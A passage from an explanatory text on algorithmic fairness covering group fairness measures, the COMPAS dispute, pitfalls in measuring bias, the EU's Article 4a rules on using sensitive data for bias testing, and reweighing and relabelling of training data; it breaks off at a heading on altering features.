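A related standard, calibration, applies to scores rather than decisions. It requires that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group repays. A calibrated score can still produce unequal positive predictive values. Suppose that, in both groups, 90% of approved applicants with high scores repay and 80% of those with middling scores do. Group A has 320 approved applicants with high scores and 40 with middling ones, while group B has 40 and 80. Then 320 of the 360 approved applicants in group A are expected to repay, and 100 of the 120 in group B, as in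 the table. So the gap between 88.9% and 83.3% need not mean that the bank has been lenient towards group B.

Researchers sort these measures into three families. Independence covers selection rates, separation covers error rates, and sufficiency covers predictive values and calibration. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites work showing that training without a fairness constraint tends to satisfy sufficiency, so a vendor whose model satisfies it may have shown little more than competent modelling.

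Other measures apply to individuals. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, but there is no generally accepted way to decide who counts as similar. In its simplest form, counterfactual fairness requires that a person's result stay the same when the auditor changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. The test that changed only the recorded language skills in Rotterdam's fraud model was of this kind. Such a test can miss discrimination through proxies, because it leaves the proxies unchanged.

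All the group measures assume a yes-or-no decision, so language models also need other tests, such as stereotype benchmarks. Many tools also assume exactly two groups. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a software package that reports group measures with their statistical uncertainty, supports only two because researchers have not agreed on how to handle more.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why even a good model generally cannot satisfy every standard at once when the groups have different base rates. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here repayment. It is 2/3 in group A and 1/2 in group B.

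Take a group of N applicants. Of these, pN would repay, and the model approves TPR × pN of them. Among the people it approves, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters for every repayer. Multiplying the two gives the number of approved defaulters, and dividing that by all the defaulters in the group, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This is 2 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for group B. Both values match the table.

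Now suppose the bank improves the model for group B until its true positive rate and positive predictive value match group A's. The model approves 160 of the 200 repayers in group B, along with 20 defaulters. The false positive rate in group B is still 10%, half of group A's, because p/(1 − p) is 1 in group B and 2 in group A. The bank could close this gap by approving 20 more defaulters from group B, but then only 160 of the group's 200 approved applicants would repay, so the positive predictive value would fall to 80%.

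Selection rates would still differ, at 60% and 50%. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only if the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would.

There is an exception for the error rates and predictive values. If the model never approves a defaulter, PPV is 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, and TPR can also be equal. Few real models come close to meeting this condition. Chouldechova also notes that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time.

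Correcting the training data cannot remove this constraint, because it follows from arithmetic about the model's decisions. Compromise is still possible. Chouldechova found that allowing even a small difference in predictive values permits a wide range of error rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial product that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with arrests over the next two years, counting anyone who scored above 4 as higher risk.

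A "positive" is now bad for the person being rated. A false positive is someone COMPAS rated as higher risk who was not rearrested, and a false negative is someone with a low score who was.

| | 3,696 Black defendants | 2,454 white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
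| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from COMPAS's error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded by citing the bottom row. A higher-risk rating was right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants, so a judge could read it much the same way for both. The company also reported similar AUCs, 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Flores and colleagues, a separate group of critics, showed that the scores were calibrated.

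ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing the test from the viewpoint of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looked very different to defendants it had wrongly marked as future criminals.

Both sides' calculations were correct. ProPublica's counts satisfy Chouldechova's identity, with 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. The first number in each product is p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate of reoffending. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, with equal predictive values, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the white rate, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9. Different base rates therefore made much of the gap unavoidable, but not all of it.

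The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the disparity either. Some critics thought a cut-off of 4 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. Criminal records don't fully explain the disparity. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

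The difference matters most when a high score leads to punishment. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which high-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If sentences range from zero to twelve months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend get about two and a half extra months on average. A false positive would do much less harm if a high score led to drug treatment or help with housing instead. For decisions about jail, ProPublica chose the better measure.

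Chouldechova calculates that if Northpointe had kept the predictive value for Black defendants the same as for white defendants and also cut their false positive rate to match, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have risen to about 70%. An alternative is to let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, although it means treating defendants differently because of race.

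Both sides used rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, this proxy is distorted, and the base rates of 51% and 39% partly reflect policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that an error in how ProPublica assembled its data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but barely changes the error rates on which ProPublica relied.

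### How the measurement goes wrong

The loan example assumes we know which applicants would repay, but a real bank observes repayment only among the people it lent to. It can therefore calculate selection rates and positive predictive values, but not true or false positive rates, unless it also lends to a random sample of the applicants the model would reject.

If the officers' past decisions are used as the correct answers instead, the test can miss the 30-point gap between creditworthy applicants. A model that reproduces those decisions exactly will have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even though the gap remains in the bank's lending.

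*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes this as the "biased ruler effect". The researchers deliberately corrupted labels in several image datasets, then compared how accurately a model outlined objects for different groups. When they raised the level of corruption in a collection of celebrity photographs from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones. A developer who had only the corrupted labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

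Flawed test labels can also create apparent differences between groups. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model on 76 images of the neck, first against experts' labels and then against labels from another, similar model. Of 63 tests for differences between groups, none was significant with the experts' labels, but 11 were significant with the automated labels, all of them comparisons by age. It is therefore worth paying for a small test set whose labels are unlikely to share the bias.

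Small groups also make measured gaps less certain. The selection rates in the loan example differ by 30 points, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/600 + 0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 24 to 36 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 5.6-point gap in positive predictive value is much less certain because it is calculated from only the 480 people who were approved. Its interval is about −2 to 13 points, which includes zero, so the bank could truthfully report "no significant difference" on that measure even though the gap could be as large as 13 points.

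Fixed thresholds ignore this uncertainty. If an employer gives two groups of 20 applicants the same 50% chance of a job, luck alone will push the ratio of their selection rates below four-fifths about 46% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 42% would pass the rule at a ratio of 0.84, even though the interval for the gap runs from roughly 7 to 9 points. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found decades ago that the rule would miss many real cases and often condemn fair employers. The EEOC's text allows for both problems, since smaller differences can count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not count if the numbers are small.

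*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a test that takes account of group size. The test uses the ordinary interval if there are at least 30 approved and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the observed counts, and draws many plausible values of the gap. The gap counts as a violation if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

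Switching to the Bayesian test can change the result. Suppose the model approves 3 of 10 people in a group, compared with 60% of everyone else. The ordinary interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 59 points, which just excludes zero. But under the Bayesian test, when the model rejects 40% of the population, a group of ten needs at least eight rejections to count as evidence of disadvantage, and this one has seven. When the model rejects 90% of the population, no group of fewer than 35 can provide such evidence, even if the model rejects every member. An auditor who finds no evidence in a group that small has learned almost nothing about whether the model disadvantages it. The EEOC suggests gathering evidence over a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere, which is more helpful than passing the model.

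Averages can hide people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose that half of each group in the loan example are women, and the approvals break down like this:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 150 of 300 (50%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 60% |
| Group B | 90 of 200 (45%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30% |
| Both | 48% | 48% | 48% |

The model approves men and women at the same rate, and its approval rates by group are still 60% and 30%. Neither comparison shows that it approves only 15% of the women in group B. The ICO warns that fairness measures usually compare groups within one category at a time and so may miss this kind of discrimination.

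Checking every combination of characteristics again leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, which average 25 people each among 1,000 applicants. Forty tests at the 5% level will also produce about two false alarms even if the model is entirely fair, so the auditor has to correct for the number of tests. An earlier proposal was to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. This reduces the effect of random variation in small groups, but it also counts a 50-point gap affecting 1% of applicants as half a point, so it gives little protection to the people most likely to need it.

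Equal results can also hide differences in how a model scores each group. A model might mark group B down for part-time work and up for long tenancies, with the two effects cancelling out on average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for this. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara regards this as proof of unequal treatment. This is a demanding standard, because if one group has lower incomes, income will contribute differently to its scores even when the model weighs everyone's income the same way.

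A developer who picks the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find a flattering one. The bank in the example would choose positive predictive value, and its critics would choose the selection rate. The same results can also look better or worse depending on whether they are reported as approvals or rejections. If a model approves 96% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which sounds excellent, but the second group's rejection rate is double the first's.

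### Choosing a measure

The best protection against this is to choose a fairness measure early. The ICO advises organisations to decide how they will address bias at the start of a project, explain why the measure suits its purpose, and record any trade-offs. It also warns that no measure can show that a system is fair overall, since a system may be equally accurate for everyone and still be one that should not exist.

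According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for choosing a fairness measure, and teams tend to follow legal requirements or their own habits. They commonly pick one measure and apply it to every protected attribute. The paper argues for involving the people the system affects.

Those people may well want something else. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants who were concerned with fair outcomes chose measures and acceptable thresholds for individual features, making 128 pairings of a feature with a measure. Participants most often chose equalised odds for the feature "foreign worker", whereas experts often default to demographic parity because it is easy to apply and familiar from the law. Only five people chose equalised odds for this feature, so the result is weak evidence for that measure, but better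 evidence that using one measure for every attribute is a poor default.

Equality may not be the right goal. The bank could equalise true positive rates by rejecting another 120 creditworthy applicants from group A, which would bring both groups to 50% and help nobody in group B. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) discusses alternatives from political philosophy. Under the "max-min" principle, associated with John Rawls, a developer judges a model by how well the worst-off group fares. Under prioritarianism, gains for disadvantaged groups count for more. A prioritarian would object to the extra rejections because they make group A worse off without helping group B. Under max-min they make no difference, since the true positive rate of the worst-off group stays at 50%.

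The bank should first consider how reliable its labels are. Its records of past approvals are suspect, so it should begin with selection rates, which don't rely on them, and treat the ratio of 0.5 as a reason to investigate. Once it has repayment results for a random sample of applicants, including some whom the model would have refused, it can make the true positive rate its main measure. That rate fits because the harm at issue is refusing people who would have repaid. The bank should still publish the other rates with their intervals, and set the largest acceptable gap before anyone runs the test.

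## Obtaining the sensitive data that bias testing needs

A developer cannot calculate any of these fairness measures without knowing which group each person belongs to. Many organisations already have their applicants' sex and age, but they seldom have data on ethnicity, disability, religion or sexual orientation. The GDPR treats all four as special category data, which nobody may use unless an exception applies. European law therefore discourages organisations from recording several of the characteristics on which it forbids discrimination.

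*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that looks for fraud among students on grants. Its tool uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Any of these could be a proxy for ethnicity, but the agency cannot check without knowing the students' ethnicity. The example comes from a Dutch audit in which the auditors had no ethnicity data. They tested instead for bias against groups that the law does not protect, which gives a first impression at best.

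Consent is one exception, but it has to be free, and someone who wants a job may not feel free to refuse. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided another exception. The AI Act created one in 2024 with Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a.

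### The conditions, applied to a hiring tool

Suppose a retail chain builds its own tool to rank job applicants. It receives 10,000 applications a year, about 2,000 of them from one ethnic minority, and shortlists roughly a fifth. The chain does not know that the tool shortlists 23% of majority applicants and 17% of minority applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use and the chain is the provider, so paragraph 1 of Article 4a applies.

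The chain may use ethnicity data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum concludes from the EU court's use of that phrase in privacy cases that a provider must define its purpose precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. "Checking for bias" would be too vague a purpose, but "comparing shortlisting rates between two ethnic groups in last year's applications" is probably specific enough. The requirement also limits how much data the chain collects. A random sample of 2,500 applicants would measure the gap to within about 4 percentage points, and all 10,000 to within about 2, so the chain needs a reason for the extra precision before it asks everyone.

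It must also meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job. The chain might first try published figures on ethnicity by postcode. These describe everyone who lives in an area, not the people who apply for jobs, so they would probably fail. The chain should note what it tried and why that was inadequate.
- (b) Technical measures must limit reuse and protect the data, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. The chain stores the key to the codes separately and keeps ethnicity in a table that neither the recruiters nor the training software can open.
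- (c) Only authorised people may have access, under confidentiality obligations. The chain names two analysts and logs every time they open the table.
- (d) No other party may receive or see the data. The chain cannot send the table to a consultant, but it can share a result such as "17% against 23%", which identifies nobody.
- (e) The chain must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If it finds no bias, only the retention period applies, so it should set one before it starts. It can keep the anonymous totals.
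- (f) The chain's GDPR records must explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked. It is best to write this before collecting anything, since an explanation written afterwards will look like an excuse.

Providers also need one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible ground, because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. For hiring tools, that duty begins only in December 2027. The Omnibus's preamble states that the permission to use sensitive data should be available sooner, so that providers can prepare, but it does not specify which ground they should cite until then.

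### Deployers and systems that are not high-risk

If the chain had bought its tool, it would be a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 10(5) did not cover deployers, but Article 4a(2) covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Any use of sensitive data must still be strictly necessary and meet all six conditions.

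The preamble gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. Another example is a Dutch dating app, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found could, and had to, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum points out that Article 10(5) gave the app's developer no way to use the sensitive data it needed, because dating apps are not high-risk. Paragraph 2 now gives developers of such apps a way to use that data.

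The paragraph ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". A deployer that does not want to know whether its system is biased can therefore leave this permission unused, although it remains liable for any discrimination. The sentence also prevents deployers that do want to test from citing the paragraph as a legal obligation under the GDPR. A private company would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and if many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

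Condition (d) also causes a problem when the tool comes from a vendor. The employer can collect the ethnicity data, but usually only the vendor can retrain the model. The employer can report a 6-point gap to the vendor but cannot share the records that would help the vendor find the cause.

### The dispute over the wording

The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, was looser, allowing the use of sensitive data where "necessary" for high-risk systems and where "necessary and proportionate" for others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported extending the permission beyond high-risk systems in principle, since no list of high-risk systems can include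 every system that might harm people. But they wanted strict necessity restored and, for other systems, the permission limited to cases where the likely harm is "sufficiently serious". They also asked for examples, and for clarity about whether lawmakers meant to extend the duty to test for bias or only the permission to use sensitive data.

The European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions took a similar position in a joint statement, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights forwarded to the Dutch Senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). They generally endorsed the extension but objected that the safeguards would apply only "as appropriate", a condition that would be hard to verify or enforce. They also argued that collecting sensitive data to audit a finished system differs from collecting it during development,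 and that proportionality requires a link to concrete duties against discrimination.

The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* is more hostile. It objects that the permission is much broader than the duty to test, that organisations do not have to ask for consent, and that they largely police themselves. It also cites a letter in which more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data.

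The Council and Parliament both raised the threshold to strict necessity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text also requires everyone who uses the permission to meet every condition, and its preamble gives permits and licences as an example. The text does not include the words "sufficiently serious", which the regulators wanted, and the Article does not exclude children's data.

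EDF is right that the safeguards depend heavily on the organisations themselves. Article 4a does not require anyone outside the organisation to approve a test in advance, and the records under condition (f) help only if a regulator reads them. The objection about consent is harder to judge. Applicants can still withhold their ethnicity, because Article 4a does not oblige them to answer questions about it. They have less choice if the organisation already holds the information, as an employer might with sick leave records, or infers it from something else.

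### What Article 4a settles

Van Bekkum identified several gaps and uncertainties in Article 10(5). The new text resolves the questions about who may test, but few of the others:

| Question | Under Article 4a |
|---|---|
| May deployers use sensitive data for testing? | Settled: yes |
| May anyone use it to test a system that is not high-risk? | Settled: yes |
| May testing cover decisions in real use, as well as the datasets used in development? | Partly settled: paragraph 1 is still tied to the datasets, but paragraph 2 is not |
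| What counts as bias? | Open: the text lists harmful effects but gives no definition |
| Which ordinary GDPR ground applies? | Open, and more difficult under paragraph 2 |
| Should people state their own ethnicity, or should the organisation apply fixed criteria? | Open |
| Does synthetic data count as anonymous? | Open |
| Who are the "other parties" in condition (d)? | Open: the wording is essentially unchanged |

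Oddly, an employer that buys a tool can apparently use sensitive data to test the tool's live decisions for bias, while the vendor may be limited to the development data. Even the employer has a duty to delete the sensitive data, which suits a single test better than continuous monitoring.

Joint guidelines by the Commission and the EDPB may provide some answers, as they will cover bias detection, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The GDPR itself may also change under a separate omnibus proposal, which was still in the legislative process in late October 2026 (Fazlioglu, 2026, *EU AI Act*).

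### Surveys

The most direct way to learn people's ethnicity is to ask them. The legal rules for special category data still apply to the answers, but a survey lets people describe themselves or decline to answer.

Surveys mislead when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose the retail chain sends its questionnaire after the hiring decisions, and 60% of shortlisted applicants reply but only 20% of rejected ones. Among those who reply, the shortlisting rate is 47% for the majority and 38% for the minority. The ratio between the two rates is 0.81, compared with 0.74 among all applicants, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

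The chain could tell that shortlisted applicants were more likely to reply, even without knowing anyone's ethnicity, because they made up about 46% of those who replied but only 22% of all applicants. Asking for ethnicity at the time of application is better, since the decision cannot then affect who answers. Asking earlier doesn't help, though, if the applicants who most expect discrimination are also the least willing to state their ethnicity.

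### Inferring ethnicity from name and address

Organisations can also estimate ethnicity from information they already hold. The usual method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a minority and the rest belong to the majority. The odds that the applicant belongs to the minority are then 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If minority members are four times as likely as majority members to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.71, which is a probability of 63%.

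This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each ethnic group. It also needs reliable figures on the ethnic makeup of both, but several European countries do not record ethnicity in their censuses. The method works poorly for people who took a spouse's surname, people of mixed descent and groups that share surnames, as many Black and white Americans do. It tends to miss minority members who live in mostly majority areas, and it does not work for most disabilities.

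The errors can distort a measured gap in either direction. Suppose 70% of the applicants whom the method labels "minority" really belong to the minority, and 90% of those labelled "majority" belong to the majority. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the tool's decisions, the measured rates are:

- labelled minority: 0.7 × 17% + 0.3 × 23% = 18.8%
- labelled majority: 0.9 × 23% + 0.1 × 17% = 22.4%

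The measured gap is 3.6 points, although the true gap is 6. The measured gap can also be larger than the true one if the tool gives lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, whatever their ethnicity, and the method labels everyone in those neighbourhoods "minority". Say the tool shortlists 12% of applicants from there and 24% from elsewhere. The measured gap is then 12 points, but with the same shares of wrong labels as before, the true rates are still about 17% and 23%.

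An analyst with only the inferred labels cannot tell which of these has happened. To check, the analyst needs the real ethnicity of at least a sample of applicants, so inference reduces the need for sensitive data without removing it. Inference also doesn't avoid the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic is special category data, so a guess about a named applicant's ethnicity very likely qualifies.

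### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. A developer can share and reuse these records with less risk to privacy, but needs a representative sample of real records to generate them. Van Bekkum observes that the developer may therefore still need legal permission to use the real records.

EDF warns that synthetic data may reproduce the biases of the original. This is a fault in data used for training, but a bias test needs the synthetic records to reproduce those biases and may miss discrimination if they don't. Suppose 40% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants have a career gap, and the tool shortlists 5% of people with a gap and 25% of everyone else. These differences alone produce shortlisting rates of 17% for minority applicants and 23% for majority applicants. If the generator gets the size of each group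 right but assigns ethnicity at random, career gaps will be equally common in both groups. The tool will then shortlist about 22% of each group, and the test will find no discrimination.

The developer can check for this by comparing results on the synthetic records with those on the real sample. Synthetic data is more useful for building and trying out a test than for determining whether a particular tool discriminates.

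### A trusted third party

A national statistics office may already know the ethnicity or origin of most applicants. The retail chain could send the office a list of applicants and the tool's decision on each. The office would match the list to its own records and return only totals, such as how many minority applicants the tool shortlisted, so the chain would never learn any individual's ethnicity.

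Condition (d) does not seem to rule this out. It stops other parties from obtaining special category data that the chain is using under Article 4a, but here the ethnicity data stays with the office that already had it. Van Bekkum read the same condition in Article 10(5) as ruling out data-sharing platforms but apparently still letting a provider receive anonymised data from a body that had collected it lawfully. But the chain would appear to breach the condition if it surveyed its applicants and passed their answers to an outside auditor.

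The third party also needs its own legal authority to match the records. A statistics office may have this under national law, but a private data broker cannot rely on Article 4a, which covers only providers and deployers. If an office offers the service, condition (a) may require the chain to use it, because a survey would be unnecessary if anonymous totals were enough to test for bias.

The totals can still mislead. An office that records country of birth instead of ethnicity will count the grandchildren of immigrants as part of the majority, and recent arrivals may be missing from its records. Statistics offices also commonly withhold figures for very small groups to protect privacy, which could hide what happens to older minority women, for example. Totals can show a gap, but not which part of an application caused it. To investigate that, the chain would have to ask the office for further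 breakdowns or collect the data itself.

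## Correcting records and trying the result in use

After measuring the gap between groups, a developer can start correcting the training data. The best corrections add new information about what the labels should have been. The others rearrange the records or guess the correct labels, which is quicker but less reliable. A sensible order of preference is to replace a bad label, collect better data, relabel or resample the records, reweigh them, and finally alter features to weaken proxies.

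### Better labels and better data

The bank in the loan example should first try to train its model on repayment instead of its officers' past approvals. The health-care software improved in a similar way when its makers stopped predicting spending alone. To get repayment results for the 520 people it turned down, the bank has to lend to some of them. Lending to a random tenth would mean 52 loans, and on the example's figures about 34 of those borrowers would default. Smaller loans would limit the loss, though people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

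If that is too expensive, other officers can reassess a sample of the old applications without seeing the names, addresses or first decision. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* advises developers to look for several possible labels and choose carefully between them.

Collecting more records can also help, if someone has checked the new labels. Developers should measure the benefit for each group separately, because overall accuracy can hide it. In the income data from the same paper, leaving out all the women's records more than doubled the gap in true positive rates but lowered the model's balanced accuracy only from 0.77 to 0.76.

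### Relabelling and resampling

Sometimes a developer has only the existing records to work with. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes several ways to remove the link between group and label in such data. Suppose the officers had approved the same numbers of applicants in the past as the model did in the loan example, which were 360 of 600 in group A (60%) and 120 of 400 in group B (30%), or 48% overall.

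Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes just enough labels to give both groups the same approval rate. For these loans, the developer turns 72 refusals in group B into approvals and 72 approvals in group A into refusals, so that 192 of 400 applicants are approved in group B and 288 of 600 in group A. To choose which labels to change, the developer trains a model to rank the applicants, then picks the highest-ranked refusals in group B and the lowest-ranked approvals in group A. These are the borderline cases, where prejudice is most likely to have changed the decision.

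Resampling produces the same totals without changing any labels. In group A, the developer deletes the records of 72 approved applicants and duplicates those of 72 refused ones, and does the opposite in group B. The developer can choose the records at random or use preferential sampling, which favours borderline cases.

In Kamiran and Calders' experiments, relabelling and preferential sampling were especially good at reducing discrimination with little loss of accuracy. This is a reason to try them before reweighing, which treats a borderline refusal and a clear-cut one alike. But both methods rely on a ranking derived from the suspect labels. If the officers were hardest on part-timers in group B, the ranking will probably put those applicants near the bottom, and relabelling will leave their refusals unchanged. Relabelling also creates false records, because people the bank refused now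 appear as approved. The developer should therefore keep the original file and a log of the changes.

### Reweighing the loan data

Reweighing keeps every record and label but gives each record a weight. During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on a record by its weight, so a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.6 counts twice as much as the same mistake on one with a weight of 0.8. The weight is:

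P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is the share of records that would have it if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore get weights above 1.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 360 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8 | 288 |
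| Group A, refused | 240 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.24 = 1.3 | 312 |
| Group B, approved | 120 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.6 | 192 |
| Group B, refused | 280 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.28 = 0.743 | 208 |

The weighted approval rate is 288/600 in group A and 192/400 in group B, or 48% in both, so an applicant's group alone no longer helps predict the officers' decision. The method is simple, easy to undo, and doesn't require inventing any labels.

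The labels still record past approvals rather than repayment. In group B, the officers refused 100 people who would have repaid, and they remain in the data as refusals, with a weight of 0.743 instead of 1. The 20 people in group B who got loans and would default now have a weight of 1.6 each. Among applicants who would repay, the weighted approval rate rises from 50% to 68% in group B but falls from 80% to 71% in group A. Among those who would default, the rate in group B rises from 10% to 19%.

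Proxies remain too, because reweighing does not alter any features. A postcode that revealed an applicant's group before still reveals it, and a model can use it to find the people the officers disliked most. The breakdown by sex from the earlier example illustrates how a pattern can survive inside a group:

| | Approval rate before | Weighted approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men, group A | 50% | 38% |
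| Women, group A | 70% | 59% |
| Men, group B | 45% | 64% |
| Women, group B | 15% | 28% |

The two groups now have equal averages, but women in group B are still far behind, and men in group A have lost 12 points. The developer could calculate weights for all four combinations instead, if each has enough records.

### When weights can undo the damage

Whether reweighing repairs a dataset depends on how the data became biased. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) treat the records as a distorted version of data from a fair world, and ask which corrections recover the fair data. They compare label bias with selection bias, in which the dataset contains too many or too few of certain people. In their model, selection bias multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group, whatever their qualifications. Reweighing also multiplies the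 odds by one factor per group, so it can cancel this bias. Label bias changes the probabilities in a way that no single factor per group can reverse.

Suppose two groups, A and B, have 1,000 applicants each. Half of each group are strong applicants and half are weak, and 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones deserve approval. Suppose also that the records either omit half of the deserving applicants in group B or list the same number of them as refusals.

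| | Deserve approval | Half missing | Half missing, reweighed | Half mislabelled | Half mislabelled, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, group A | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 71% |
| Weak, group A | 20% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 13% |
| Strong, group B | 80% | 67% | 75% | 40% | 55% |
| Weak, group B | 20% | 11% | 16% | 10% | 17% |

Reweighing restores equal approval rates for equally qualified applicants when records are missing, although the shared rate is a little below the true one. If the labels are wrong instead, reweighing equalises the groups' overall approval rates but leaves the rate for strong applicants 16 points lower in group B than in group A, which a check of overall rates would not show.

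*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a similar form of reweighting does recover from label bias, as does requiring equal opportunity during training, while equalised odds and demographic parity do not. The apparent contradiction arises because this proof concerns the best yes-or-no rule, while Favier and colleagues consider the whole distribution of labels. A bank that approves anyone with a predicted chance above 50% would wrongly refuse the strong applicants in group B if it used the mislabelled records (40%), but would rightly approve them after reweighing (55%). If it could afford only 300 loans and ranked the applicants, it would still choose the strong ones in group A first, even after reweighing.

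Reweighing also assumes that the groups would have equal approval rates in a fair world. Favier and colleagues consider an alternative they call "We're All Equal", in which people with the same qualifications have the same chance of approval but the groups' overall rates may differ. In the loan example, 67% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. The bank has to judge whether that difference is an injustice it should correct, because no calculation can settle this.

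Another method bases its weights on a theory of how the labels became biased. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that whoever assigned the labels was trying to be accurate but may have been biased. If so, training on the weighted data amounts to training on the true labels. Biased records alone cannot confirm this assumption, so the method does not replace checking some of the labels.

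### Altering the features

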